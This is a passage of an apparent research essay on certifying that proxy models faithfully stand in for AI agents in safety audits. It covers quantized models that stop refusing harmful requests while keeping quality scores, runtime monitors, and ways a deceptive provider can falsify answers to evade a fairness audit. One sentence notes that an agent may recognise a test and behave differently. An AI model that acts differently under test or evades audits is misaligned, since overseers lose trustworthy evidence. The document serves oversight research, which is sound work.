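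An importance sample that finds no differences can even be weaker evidence than an ordinary sample of the same size. In the payments example, 10,000 ordinary requests without a difference give a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 3,300. If the auditor instead draws half of the 10,000 from the suspicious group, only 5,000 come from the other 99.9% of traffic, and the limit for traffic as a whole rises to about 1 in 1,700. Sampling more from the suspicious group makes differences easier to find if the suspicion is right, but the auditor cannot count the suspicion as evidence that the rest of the traffic is safe.

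## Cases where one model already stands in for another

Developers, regulators and researchers already judge some models by studying others. Few state what makes two models close enough for this, so the table gives the criterion each practice depends on.

| What people study | What stays in use | Criterion, stated or tacit |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model that counts as safe | A new model | Benchmark scores no higher, and no known difference that raises the risk |
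| The uncompressed original | A compressed version | Quality of answers about the same |
| One snapshot or size of a model | Another snapshot or size | Same name or family |
| A formula fitted to a model's predictions | A clinical prediction model | Share of the variation in predictions explained |
| A small open model's probabilities | A closed agent | Correct actions score higher than wrong ones |
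| A Markov chain | A language-model agent | Transition frequencies in a few dozen runs |

### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which pose "systemic risks" such as enabling large-scale cyberattacks or escaping human control. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

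Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" and skip part of the work. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out, or its provider has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
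2. The provider of the new model knows enough about the reference's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a provider's own models, and for any other model if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model qualifies if it meets three more:

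1. After working through the ways the risk could arise, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

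The provider must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

A provider whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release, or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must still run its own evaluations and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

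The appendix with these rules gives no numerical thresholds for "negligible" or "sufficiently wide". According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on thresholds.

The one-sided benchmark condition makes sense for risks that depend on capability, because a model that cannot write malware cannot help anyone attack a network. But benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of how a model uses its capabilities. Only the last condition covers differences in tendencies, and it counts only those that the provider knows about or has reason to expect. Suppose similar rules applied to the payments example, with Proxy A as the company's current model and the agent as its successor. A benchmark of a few thousand requests would most likely give both the same score, and the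 company would know of no difference, so the successor would qualify. It would then be exempt from the independent evaluation that might have found the harmful payments.

A model released before July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through the code's assessment. Premise 2 of the proxy audit, that the proxy is safe, may then rest only on the absence of reasons to doubt it. Small increases in risk could add up if each release served as the reference for the next. The appendix does not explicitly forbid this, but its wording seems to rule it out, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it.

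### Quality scores for compressed models

Developers often compress a language model by storing its parameters at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Many then check that the answers are still good and assume that the original's safety results still apply. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using six baseline configurations and 45 compressed ones.

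In ten of the 45, quality held or nearly held while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The table shows six of these ten. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text. The GPTQ and AWQ methods store each parameter in about four bits, and the Q2_K format uses between two and three.

| Compressed model | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
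|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven versions made with GPTQ or AWQ were among the ten. Some other versions got worse in quality and also refused less, so a quality check would have caught them. The three mildest levels of compression changed refusal rates by less than 3 points, so the original model's safety results carried over to those versions, at least for refusals.

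No fixed correction could make quality scores a reliable guide to how often a compressed model refuses harmful requests. In three of the six models, versions with better quality scores refused more of these requests, and in the other three they refused fewer, though each trend rests on only a few levels of compression. In the terms of value equivalence, matching the original model on quality does not limit how much the compressed model can differ from it in refusals.

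Comparing the models' internals would not have helped either. Language models have a direction in their internal activity associated with refusing. In every GPTQ and AWQ version that Kadadekar examined, this direction was almost the same as in the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in versions that had largely stopped refusing.

A language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. A second model relabelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Its labels did not change any of the ten versions' categories. No human checked the labels. Larger models may withstand compression better.

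Kadadekar also built a lightweight screen based on changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all ten versions for direct safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. But Kadadekar set its weights and cutoffs using the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on others. Kadadekar recommends using it only to decide which versions need safety tests, not as evidence that the others are safe.

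### Results carried between snapshots and sizes

Researchers make a similar inference when they test one version of a model and draw conclusions about another. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) call this the *surrogate fallacy* in *Chasing Shadows*. Examples include generalising from a small model to a large one, or from Meta's open Llama models to OpenAI's commercial GPT models. Often the only basis for the inference is that the models share a name or family, which doesn't show that they behave alike.

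Fifteen researchers reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. They found the surrogate fallacy in more than 20% of the papers. More than 20% had a related fault, *model ambiguity*, in which readers cannot tell exactly which version of a model was used.

These figures count unsupported inferences, and some of the conclusions may still be true. But Evertz and colleagues also found in experiments that a model's snapshot and compression level affected how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). Neighbouring releases can also differ greatly, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated hacking exercises. Using the newer model's result for the older one would give a false clearance, and using the older model's result for the newer one would give a false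 alarm.

An exact model name is weak evidence of which model is running, since *Model Equality Testing* flagged about a third of the commercial endpoints it checked as differing from the reference model. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared open and closed models and found that an explanation of one model may not hold for another, even when the two give similar answers.

Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to report the exact model snapshot, or at least the date of access, and the level of compression, so that readers know which model a result describes. Extending the result to another model still requires an experiment on that model.

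### Surrogates for clinical prediction models

Planting known flaws in a model is a good way to find out whether an auditor can detect them without seeing inside it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes after six months. They then made 24 copies, each with one flaw:

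- In eight copies, the model understated the risk for a particular group, such as women with a certain loss of vision.
- In eight, a known risk factor had the reverse of its usual effect.
- In eight, the predicted risk jumped or dropped abruptly at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only invent patients and read the audited model's predictions for them. In each audit, it had to write a surrogate formula and list any problems it found.

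The researchers scored each surrogate by *R*², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate explained. For comparison with Astra's surrogates, which had a median of 128 terms, they fitted a standard surrogate with 42 terms.

| Kind of model | *R*², Astra's surrogate | *R*², standard surrogate | Flawed models in which Astra found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 |
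| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 23 of 24 |

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. This does not show that the surrogates exposed the flaws, because Liu and Yang scored the separate list of problems, which Astra could have compiled directly from its queries. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. That flaw was in a logistic regression, the kind of model with the most faithful surrogates.

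A surrogate can also have a high *R*² and miss a flaw as large as the planted ones. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right for 93% of patients but misses a shift of 1 in the log-odds of the other 7%. Its mean squared error is 0.07. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, the surrogate's *R*² is 0.953, above the study's threshold of 0.95.

The lists of problems were long and needed checking. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check against the model, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but smaller than the threshold. About 15% described something the program could not find in the model. But the planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits. Anyone with query access can check a reported problem the same way the program did.

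A script written by people who knew what kinds of flaw to look for found all 24. Astra's prompt also named those kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

### Small open models that score a closed agent's actions

Operators want to know which of an agent's actions to trust before they take effect. The agent's own token probabilities might help, but providers of closed models usually hide them. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses an open model's probabilities instead. The open model takes the same conversation and the proposed action as input, then scores the action in one of several ways.

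The simplest is to ask the open model whether the action is correct and read off the probability of "yes". Another is to calculate how likely the open model would have been to write the same details, such as the amount of a payment. Some details are likely whatever the customer asked for, so a refined score subtracts the log-probability of the same action *o* when the request is hidden:

score(*o*) = log *P*(*o* | context and request) − log *P*(*o* | context without the request)

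The criterion is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The open model does not need to choose the same actions as the agent, or even be able to do the agent's job.

The score reached 0.825 on difficult programming problems, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. That result came from a large open model and only 139 solutions. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the average advantage over stated confidence across five other sets of tasks was only 0.022. For three other agents on a set of simple tool calls, the advantage was 0.07 to 0.28.

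Operators can also run an agent several times and trust the actions it repeats. This worked poorly for two agents that produced the same action about 95% of the time, whether or not it was correct. For those agents, the open model's score beat repetition by 0.14 and 0.19. For agents that varied more, the two methods did about equally well.

No single score worked in every setting. When a request lacked a necessary detail, the "yes" probability did no better than chance. Sometimes a score ranked wrong actions above correct ones, because the most natural-looking action was wrong. The operator therefore needs labelled examples from each setting to find out whether a high score there indicates a correct action or a wrong one.

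The score can still be useful. Accepting only the better-scoring half of actions raised the share of correct ones by 5 to 16 percentage points on two sets of naturally occurring errors. Zhao and colleagues also showed the scores to the agent as it worked. On command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, a significantly larger gain than random numbers produced. On app-based tasks, it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers helped just as much, so that gain did not come from the information in the scores.

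These experiments measured whether actions were correct, not whether they were harmful. A scorer that perfectly imitated the payments agent would rate the agent's harmful payments as entirely normal.

### Markov chains fitted to agents

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, use a Markov chain to predict when an agent is heading for trouble. A developer first chooses some yes-or-no facts about the situation, for example whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often one state follows another in the agent's logs and estimates the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

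(*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*)

where *nᵢⱼ* is the number of moves from *i* to *j* in the logs, *nᵢ* is the number of all moves from *i*, and *kᵢ* is the number of states that could possibly follow *i*. The added 1 keeps the program from treating a move as impossible just because the logs do not contain it. A model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state, and the monitor steps in when this falls below a threshold.

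In tests on a simulated household agent, when the monitor warned the agent of the danger, the share of tasks with unsafe behaviour fell from 40.6% to 14.1% and task completion fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with warnings given at random, so some of the improvement from warnings may have come from the interruption itself, as with the random numbers in *Proxy Confidence*.

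They also tested the monitor on a driving system that is not a language model. It warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a setting that raised false alarms in every safe scenario.

Each chain came from only 30 runs. The researchers calculated how many runs would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability of staying safe. The household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the task. The driving system would need 185 to 1,016, using a method that treats moves absent from the logs as impossible. Some moves between states in that system have a probability below 1 in 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past.

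With so few runs, the estimate of a rare danger depends mostly on the formula. Thirty episodes of the payments agent contain 3,000 requests, and most likely none of them is special. If each request can end with or without harm, the formula gives a probability of harm of 1/3,002, which is over thirty times the true value. Plain counting gives zero, and an auditor can't tell from the logs which estimate is closer.

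Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) had even less data for each state in *ATLAS*. They recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs of at most 20 steps on each. A language model sorted the agent's actions and their results into categories, and an algorithm built a chain by merging points in the logs that were followed by similar sequences. One chain had 57 states built from at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. If an event never follows a state in seven visits, its true probability could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence.

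The chains did contain useful information about how to succeed. When a program used them to suggest the next step to a much smaller language model, that model's successes rose from 1 to 23 out of 60 attempts. This is a good test of whether the chains can serve as guides, but an auditor would need to know whether their probabilities match the original agent's behaviour in new runs, which this experiment did not test.

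The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* needs no proxy. It fixes the model's random seed so that the model always gives the same answer in the same state, then queries the model in every state the model can reach. The environment's transition probabilities are also known, so the result has no sampling error.

In the largest completed case, a small Llama model traded shares in a simplified market with 691 reachable states. The check took about 11 minutes and gave a 15% probability of bankruptcy. A model that reasons at length before each answer did not finish the same task within five hours. The results are exact only for a model without memory, using that seed and prompt in that simulated market.

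### What separated the stand-ins that worked

How closely a proxy imitated its original did not predict whether it worked. Astra found every flaw in the neural networks, even though their surrogates were the least faithful. The open models that scored agents' actions did not need to match the agents' behaviour. The compressed models kept their originals' quality and even the internal direction associated with refusing, but some stopped refusing most harmful requests.

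One difference is that, in the more successful cases, researchers compared the stand-in's output with the outcome that mattered, measured on the target itself. Liu and Yang knew where the flaws were, Zhao and colleagues knew which actions were correct, and Wang and colleagues recorded actual violations. Developers who rely on quality scores to clear a compressed model measure something other than the outcome that matters, and researchers who commit the surrogate fallacy don't take any measurements on the target.

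The successful methods also mostly help people decide where to look or when to intervene. A wrong suggestion from Astra leads to a few extra queries. The quality shortcut and the EU exemption, by contrast, let a model skip some of the tests that could reveal a mistake. Reviewing only an agent's low-scoring actions falls between these two cases, because the high-scoring ones go ahead without review.

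A proxy may still justify skipping a test in some cases. Mild compression left refusal rates almost unchanged in all six models, so skipping the refusal tests for those versions would have done little harm. But the developer could not have known this from the quality scores, which also held up in versions that lost most of their refusals.

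## What a certificate of faithfulness should state

A *certificate* of faithfulness is a stated guarantee that a proxy is close enough to an agent for a named audit decision. The auditor should start from the decision and ask at each step what could make a finding about the proxy false of the agent. This leads to seven parts:

1. The decision, and the amount of harm that would change it. Nobody can judge closeness until the auditor sets this limit.
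2. The exact version of the agent, including its parameters, numerical precision, instructions, tools and permissions. Some compressed models refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals whose names they shared.
3. The distribution of situations in which the auditor compared the two. Proxy A matches the agent almost perfectly on ordinary traffic and never on special requests.
4. The criterion and its tolerance. A small disagreement rate per action can add up to a large one over a long episode.
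5. The confidence level, and the number of independent trials behind it. Even perfect agreement in a sample leaves room for rare disagreements.
6. What the auditor claims about situations that someone could bring about on purpose. Past invoices reveal nothing about a phrase that only a fraudster would use, so the correct entry here may be "nothing".
7. The events that void the certificate, such as retraining, a new tool or a change in the mix of requests. An adversary who waits for an irrevocable certificate can do harm for as long as people rely on it.

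### Context of use in engineering

Engineers already judge simulations in a similar way. A company that makes heart valves may simulate blood flow through a new design as well as testing it physically, and a regulator must then decide how far to trust the simulation. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for this called V&V 40 (for "verification and validation"). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Under both, a model is credible only for a *context of use*, meaning its role and scope in answering a particular question.

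Pathmanathan (2024), in FDA slides of the same title, explains that the question should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads. The manufacturer then states how the model will help answer the question and what other evidence will count. After that, it assesses the *model risk*, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that hurts someone.

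Slides on the US National Institutes of Health's IMAG wiki about the standard divide this risk into the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be. For a bench test, for example, the manufacturer might use one sample, several, or enough to draw a statistical conclusion.

This division is useful for proxies. A proxy that only suggests which requests to try on the agent has little influence, because the agent's own response determines the result. A proxy whose good behaviour lets the agent skip its tests has a lot of influence, as do the reference models in the EU's code of practice. The evidence required should depend on which of these roles the proxy has and how much damage the agent could do.

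The FDA also asks manufacturers to explain why their planned evidence would be sufficient before they collect it, and to reassess it afterwards. An auditor who sets the tolerance after seeing the agreement rate can always find one that the proxy meets. If the plan proves impossible, the IMAG slides suggest redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence required. CMAC's *Stage 7*, guidance from a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, instead calls for more development or validation. The auditor of a payments agent could likewise collect more episodes or certify the agent only for payments under $100.

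Engineering standards differ on who should decide how much evidence is enough. NASA's standard prescribes a level of evidence for each degree of risk, while V&V 40 leaves the choice to the organisation that uses the model, according to *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, an article from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS. NASA's approach looks safer for AI audits, because a developer that sets its own level has a commercial reason to set it low. But nobody has the long record of audited agents that would show which levels work.

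The comparison with engineering has limits. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes those fitted purely to data. Physical laws give an engineer some reason to trust a simulation beyond the tested conditions, but an auditor has no such reason to trust a proxy fitted to an agent's logs. An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a heart valve can't do. A later draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies context of use to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It uses only the high-level concepts of V&V 40 and adds a section on keeping a model credible over its life cycle.

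### When the proxy does the choosing

ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), a worked example of the standard, uses a model to identify the worst-case size of a knee-implant component so that engineers know which size to fatigue-test. Every stress the model calculates could be wrong and it would still serve this purpose, as long as it identified the worst size correctly.

Ma and Zhao worked out the general theory of such choices, in which a model scores a pool of *N* candidate designs and the user takes the one with the highest score. They show that near-perfect accuracy is compatible with the worst possible choice. Suppose that half of a million candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The model scores every candidate correctly except for one worthless candidate, to which it gives 1.1. Its *R*² is

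1 − 1.1² / 250,000 = 0.999995

and it chooses the worthless candidate. Conversely, a model that multiplies every true value by ten has a terrible *R*² and always chooses the best.

Choosing the top score also picks out errors in the model's favour. If 100 candidates are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Ma and Zhao prove that this exaggeration grows no faster than the square root of log *N*, and that it can grow that fast.

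The exact criterion for safe selection is *rank preservation*. The candidate the model scores highest is within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if the model never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If the best candidate in a pool were better than the top-scored one by more than ε, a rank-preserving model would have scored it higher. Conversely, if the model reverses two candidates that differ by more than ε, it scores the worse one highest in the pool that contains only those two.

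A random sample is a poor way to check a model used for selection. Let *p* be the share of all candidates that the model overrates by more than some tolerance. The probability that it overrates the one it chooses can be as high as

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.1% and *N* = 1,000, this probability is 63%. To keep it below 1% for pools of 100, an auditor who measures random candidates must show that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 measurements without a bad error. In each round of a *selection-aware audit*, the auditor instead draws a pool, lets the model choose a candidate, and measures only that candidate. About 300 rounds without a bad error are enough.

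That audit shows only that the chosen candidates are about as good as the model predicted. To show that they are also close to the best in their pools, an auditor has to look for good candidates that the model underrates. One way is to compare each choice with a fresh candidate from outside the pool. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of 1%, this takes about 60,000 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design can do much better in the worst case.

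Tests of the theory covered 1,728 settings of two standard learning programs and 15,625 neural-network designs, all with known true values. Two models trained by the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When used to choose from pools of 1,000, one never overrated the chosen candidate and the other always did. A random audit can also be too pessimistic, since another model overrated 4.8% of random candidates but none of those chosen with it.

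Across 432 models, the researchers tested how closely two measures tracked the gap between the chosen candidates and the best. Over six test conditions, the rank correlation with this gap was 0.89–0.99 for the measure that compares choices with fresh candidates, and 0.33–0.80 for *R*². With only 120 rounds per audit, the first measure's range fell to 0.80–0.94. Its high correlations are expected because it samples the selection process it is meant to predict. The low correlations for *R*² are the more useful finding, since people usually report *R*².

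Ma and Zhao also measured how much the source of candidates can change before a passed audit stops being valid. When they made weak candidates more common, models exceeded their permitted failure rate only after the candidate distribution had shifted by about 0.2 in total variation. The worst-case theory gave no guarantee even at 0.03. A new audit of 120 measurements restored a valid guarantee in all 48 cases.

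The model's own predictions can't serve as evidence for renewing the certificate. Suppose two candidates are worth 0 and 1, the model predicts the reverse, and a program counts each prediction as a measurement. The program's estimated uncertainty steadily shrinks, and it certifies the wrong candidate without making any real measurements. An auditor makes the same mistake by adding the proxy's simulated episodes to the record of the agent's behaviour.

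Auditing a single agent differs from choosing a design. Ordinary customers decide which requests the agent receives, so a random sample of traffic is the right test for harm that happens by chance. And unlike a designer, who learns a lot about a design from one measurement, an auditor learns almost nothing about a one-in-a-million harm from one episode. Ma and Zhao extend their theory to choosing among a fixed list of policies, treating each real episode as one noisy measurement. But distinguishing an agent that causes one harmful episode per million from one that causes two would take tens of millions of episodes. Ma and Zhao also leave open how to certify a change to a policy when one error affects later decisions.

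Selection still enters an audit in several ways. A company may use proxies to pick the safest of 100 versions of an agent, or a developer may build many proxies and submit the most flattering. A fraudster also selects, by trying many requests and keeping the one that works. To account for the fraudster's selection, the auditor can borrow from the selection-aware audit and repeat the fraudster's search. If 300 independent searches of 1,000 attempts each produce no harmful payment, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such searches would succeed. The auditor can put this bound in the sixth part of the certificate, along with the size of the searches and what the searchers knew.

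### Checking that the answers came from the agent

These numbers are meaningless if the provider falsified the agent's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few answers a provider may need to falsify to mislead a fairness audit. The auditor compares how often a model gives two groups of people a positive answer, such as a loan approval. With 200 questions per group, a provider can hide a one-percentage-point difference by changing two answers.

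Their remedy is to hide the audit questions from the provider:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of questions. The provider answers them all and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
2. The auditor picks a smaller set at random and fetches those answers by *private information retrieval*. The provider computes its reply from an encrypted request, so it can't tell which answers it is returning.
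3. The auditor includes a few *canaries*, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from using the provider's public service. A changed canary exposes the provider.

If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries goes unrecognised with probability *q*, the auditor detects the changes with probability

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

With five canaries and *q* = 0.8, the probability of detecting a provider that changes two of 400 answers is 2%. If the provider must answer 2,000 questions without knowing which 400 count, it needs to change 220 answers for a 95% chance of passing, according to the formula of Godinot and colleagues. This raises the probability of detection to 37%.

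This probably overstates the benefit. Their theorem proves that 220 changes are enough, but the provider may need fewer. If about half of each group gets a positive answer, a normal approximation suggests that 84 would be enough, and the probability of detection would then be 16%. On three real data sets, Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding the questions often doubled the probability of detection, but they used the same formula. Detection remained very unlikely where one group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 canaries.

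Hiding the questions would protect an audit of rare harm even less. Among 30 million payment requests, about 300 are special. A provider who can recognise them could falsify all 300 answers without needing to know which ones the auditor will fetch, and a canary drawn from ordinary traffic would almost never be one of them. The auditor would need canaries that are special requests, perhaps taken from customers' complaints.

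Such knowledge protects the auditor only while it stays secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) represent an auditor's prior knowledge as the set of models the auditor would find plausible. If the provider knows this set and it includes a fair model, the provider can give that model's answers and appear both fair and honest. They therefore propose that the auditor keep a private set of questions with known correct answers and reject any provider that gets too many wrong. This limits how much unfairness the provider can hide. The theory assumes that an honest provider always passes, so the auditor has to tolerate as many errors as an honest but mediocre model would make. A dishonest provider can use that margin to hide some unfairness.

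A provider may also run the wrong model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. It also reports that, by a rough measure, some companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 matched a reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time.

Their method checks whether a stated model, with stated settings, produced a given text. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The usual sampling program adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by a temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

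*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model and seed can calculate which token the model should have picked. The verifier feeds the provider's whole text through a trusted copy of the model and finds the expected token at each position. Where the provider's token differs, the gap between the two tokens' totals measures how suspicious the difference is. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on various hardware.

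When Zhao and colleagues replayed whole episodes, one tiny numerical difference could change everything after it. Comparing token by token avoids this problem because the verifier always continues from the provider's actual text, and over 98% of tokens match. The test distinguished a model stored at four-bit precision from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A second version, in which the provider also sends compressed records of the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens. Small changes are harder to detect when honest providers use different hardware. For one model, the differences between two kinds of chip made it difficult to detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

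The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, so if the model is closed, the check must be run by the developer or someone else with access to its parameters. When Goyal and colleagues tested ways of catching false answers, access to a model's early layers helped most. DiFR confirms that the right model wrote the text, but not that the tool results and messages in its input were genuine.

An auditor should be equally careful with a proxy from the provider. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a surrogate can score high on fidelity and still look fairer than the model it describes.

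### A certificate for the payments agent

Suppose the company will allow a payments agent only if at most one episode in a million contains a harmful payment. The original agent has about one such episode in 1,000, so it fails by a wide margin.

Now suppose that the company retrains the agent, and that the auditor has proved that Proxy A never makes a harmful payment in any state. Any harmful payment by the new agent is then a disagreement with Proxy A, so a limit on disagreement is also a limit on harm. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 3 million independent episodes in which the two agree throughout (2,995,731, to be exact). That is 300 million requests, or 30 days of traffic for a service that handles 10 million a day. If they do agree, the auditor can issue this certificate:

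| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and limit | Allow the agent to make payments without human review if at most 1 episode in 1,000,000 contains a harmful payment |
| Agent | The retrained model, identified by a digest of its parameters, with its precision, sampling settings, instructions, tools and spending limits |
| Situations | Random episodes of 100 requests from the company's traffic in November 2026, run in a copy of the payment system |
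| Criterion and tolerance | In each state the agent reaches, its action has the same effect as Proxy A's; at most 1 episode in 1,000,000 contains an exception |
| Confidence and evidence | 95%, from 3,000,000 independent episodes without an exception; Proxy A never makes a harmful payment, by the attached proof and definition of harm |
| Situations created on purpose | No harmful payment in 300 searches of 1,000 attempts each, by testers with a customer's access; at 95% confidence, at most 1% of such searches succeed; no claim about longer or better informed searches |
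| Void if | Anyone changes the agent, its tools or its limits; the company adds a new kind of customer or payment; 7 harmful episodes occur within 30 days; a year passes |

The auditor should also record how the answers were checked, for instance by applying DiFR to a random sample of episodes.

The auditor has to fix the number of episodes in advance. A plan that allows one disagreement needs about 4.7 million episodes for the same limit. An auditor who planned on 3 million, saw one disagreement and carried on to 4.7 million would have two chances to pass, so the true confidence would be below 95%.

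The rule about seven harmful episodes allows for bad luck. If the agent caused harm exactly at the limit, the company would expect three harmful episodes in 30 days, and would see seven or more in only about 3% of 30-day periods. A company that worries more about harm than about interruptions would choose a smaller number. Either way, it must be able to detect harmful payments after they happen.

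The entry for situations created on purpose is much weaker than the rest. A 1% chance per search may be unacceptable if thousands of fraudsters are searching. The company could change the decision, for example by allowing the agent to pay only suppliers that a person has approved.

### When a proxy earns its cost

The auditor could have reached the same limit without a proxy. If 3 million episodes of the agent contain no harmful payment, the rule of three applies directly to harm. The comparison with Proxy A requires just as many episodes of the agent, plus a proof about the proxy. The comparison is also easier to fail, because a harmless disagreement counts against the agent. At $1.43 an episode, the lowest price for a software repair in *EarlyEval*, either test would cost about $4.3 million.

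If Proxy A is harmless and matches the agent in all but one episode in a million, the company could use Proxy A instead of the agent, as Rudin would recommend. To justify keeping the agent, the company needs a reason, for example that the agent is faster or cheaper, or that the proxy can check actions but cannot do the whole job.

A proxy can be worth using when harm is hard to recognise. If a person needs one minute to judge whether an episode was harmful, judging 3 million episodes takes 50,000 hours. A program can compare the agent's actions with the proxy's, so that people need to review only the episodes where they differ. This saves little time with a proxy like B, which disagrees with the agent in almost every episode.

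Testing whether a proxy agrees with the agent over whole episodes can also be useful when the auditor has many questions. Such agreement covers even questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the test, provided that the auditor can answer them for the proxy. An auditor who tested directly for harmful payments and later wants to know about leaks of customer data has to go through the records again.

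A proxy saves the most measurements when it is used to decide what to test. Ma and Zhao prove that, however bad the model is, using it this way cannot make a false conclusion more likely, as long as every certified conclusion rests on real measurements alone. A bad model can still waste measurements. In one of their experiments, a good model reduced the measurements needed to reach a target from 204 to 94. A deliberately biased model did worse than random search for most of the budget, but measuring its suggestions still showed which were bad. When the biased model was trusted without measurement, it predicted a value of 0.43, but the actual value was 0.34.

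Whether a model reduces the number of measurements needed for certification itself depends on the goal. Ma and Zhao prove that it cannot when the goal is to certify the best item on a fixed list and measuring one item reveals nothing about the others. When any good enough design will do, a model can screen 100 candidates for each one measured. On the neural-network designs, this reduced the measurements per certified design by a factor of 25, or by a factor of 14 when training and auditing the model are included for a search that certifies 100 designs. Using the model became worthwhile after about four certified designs.

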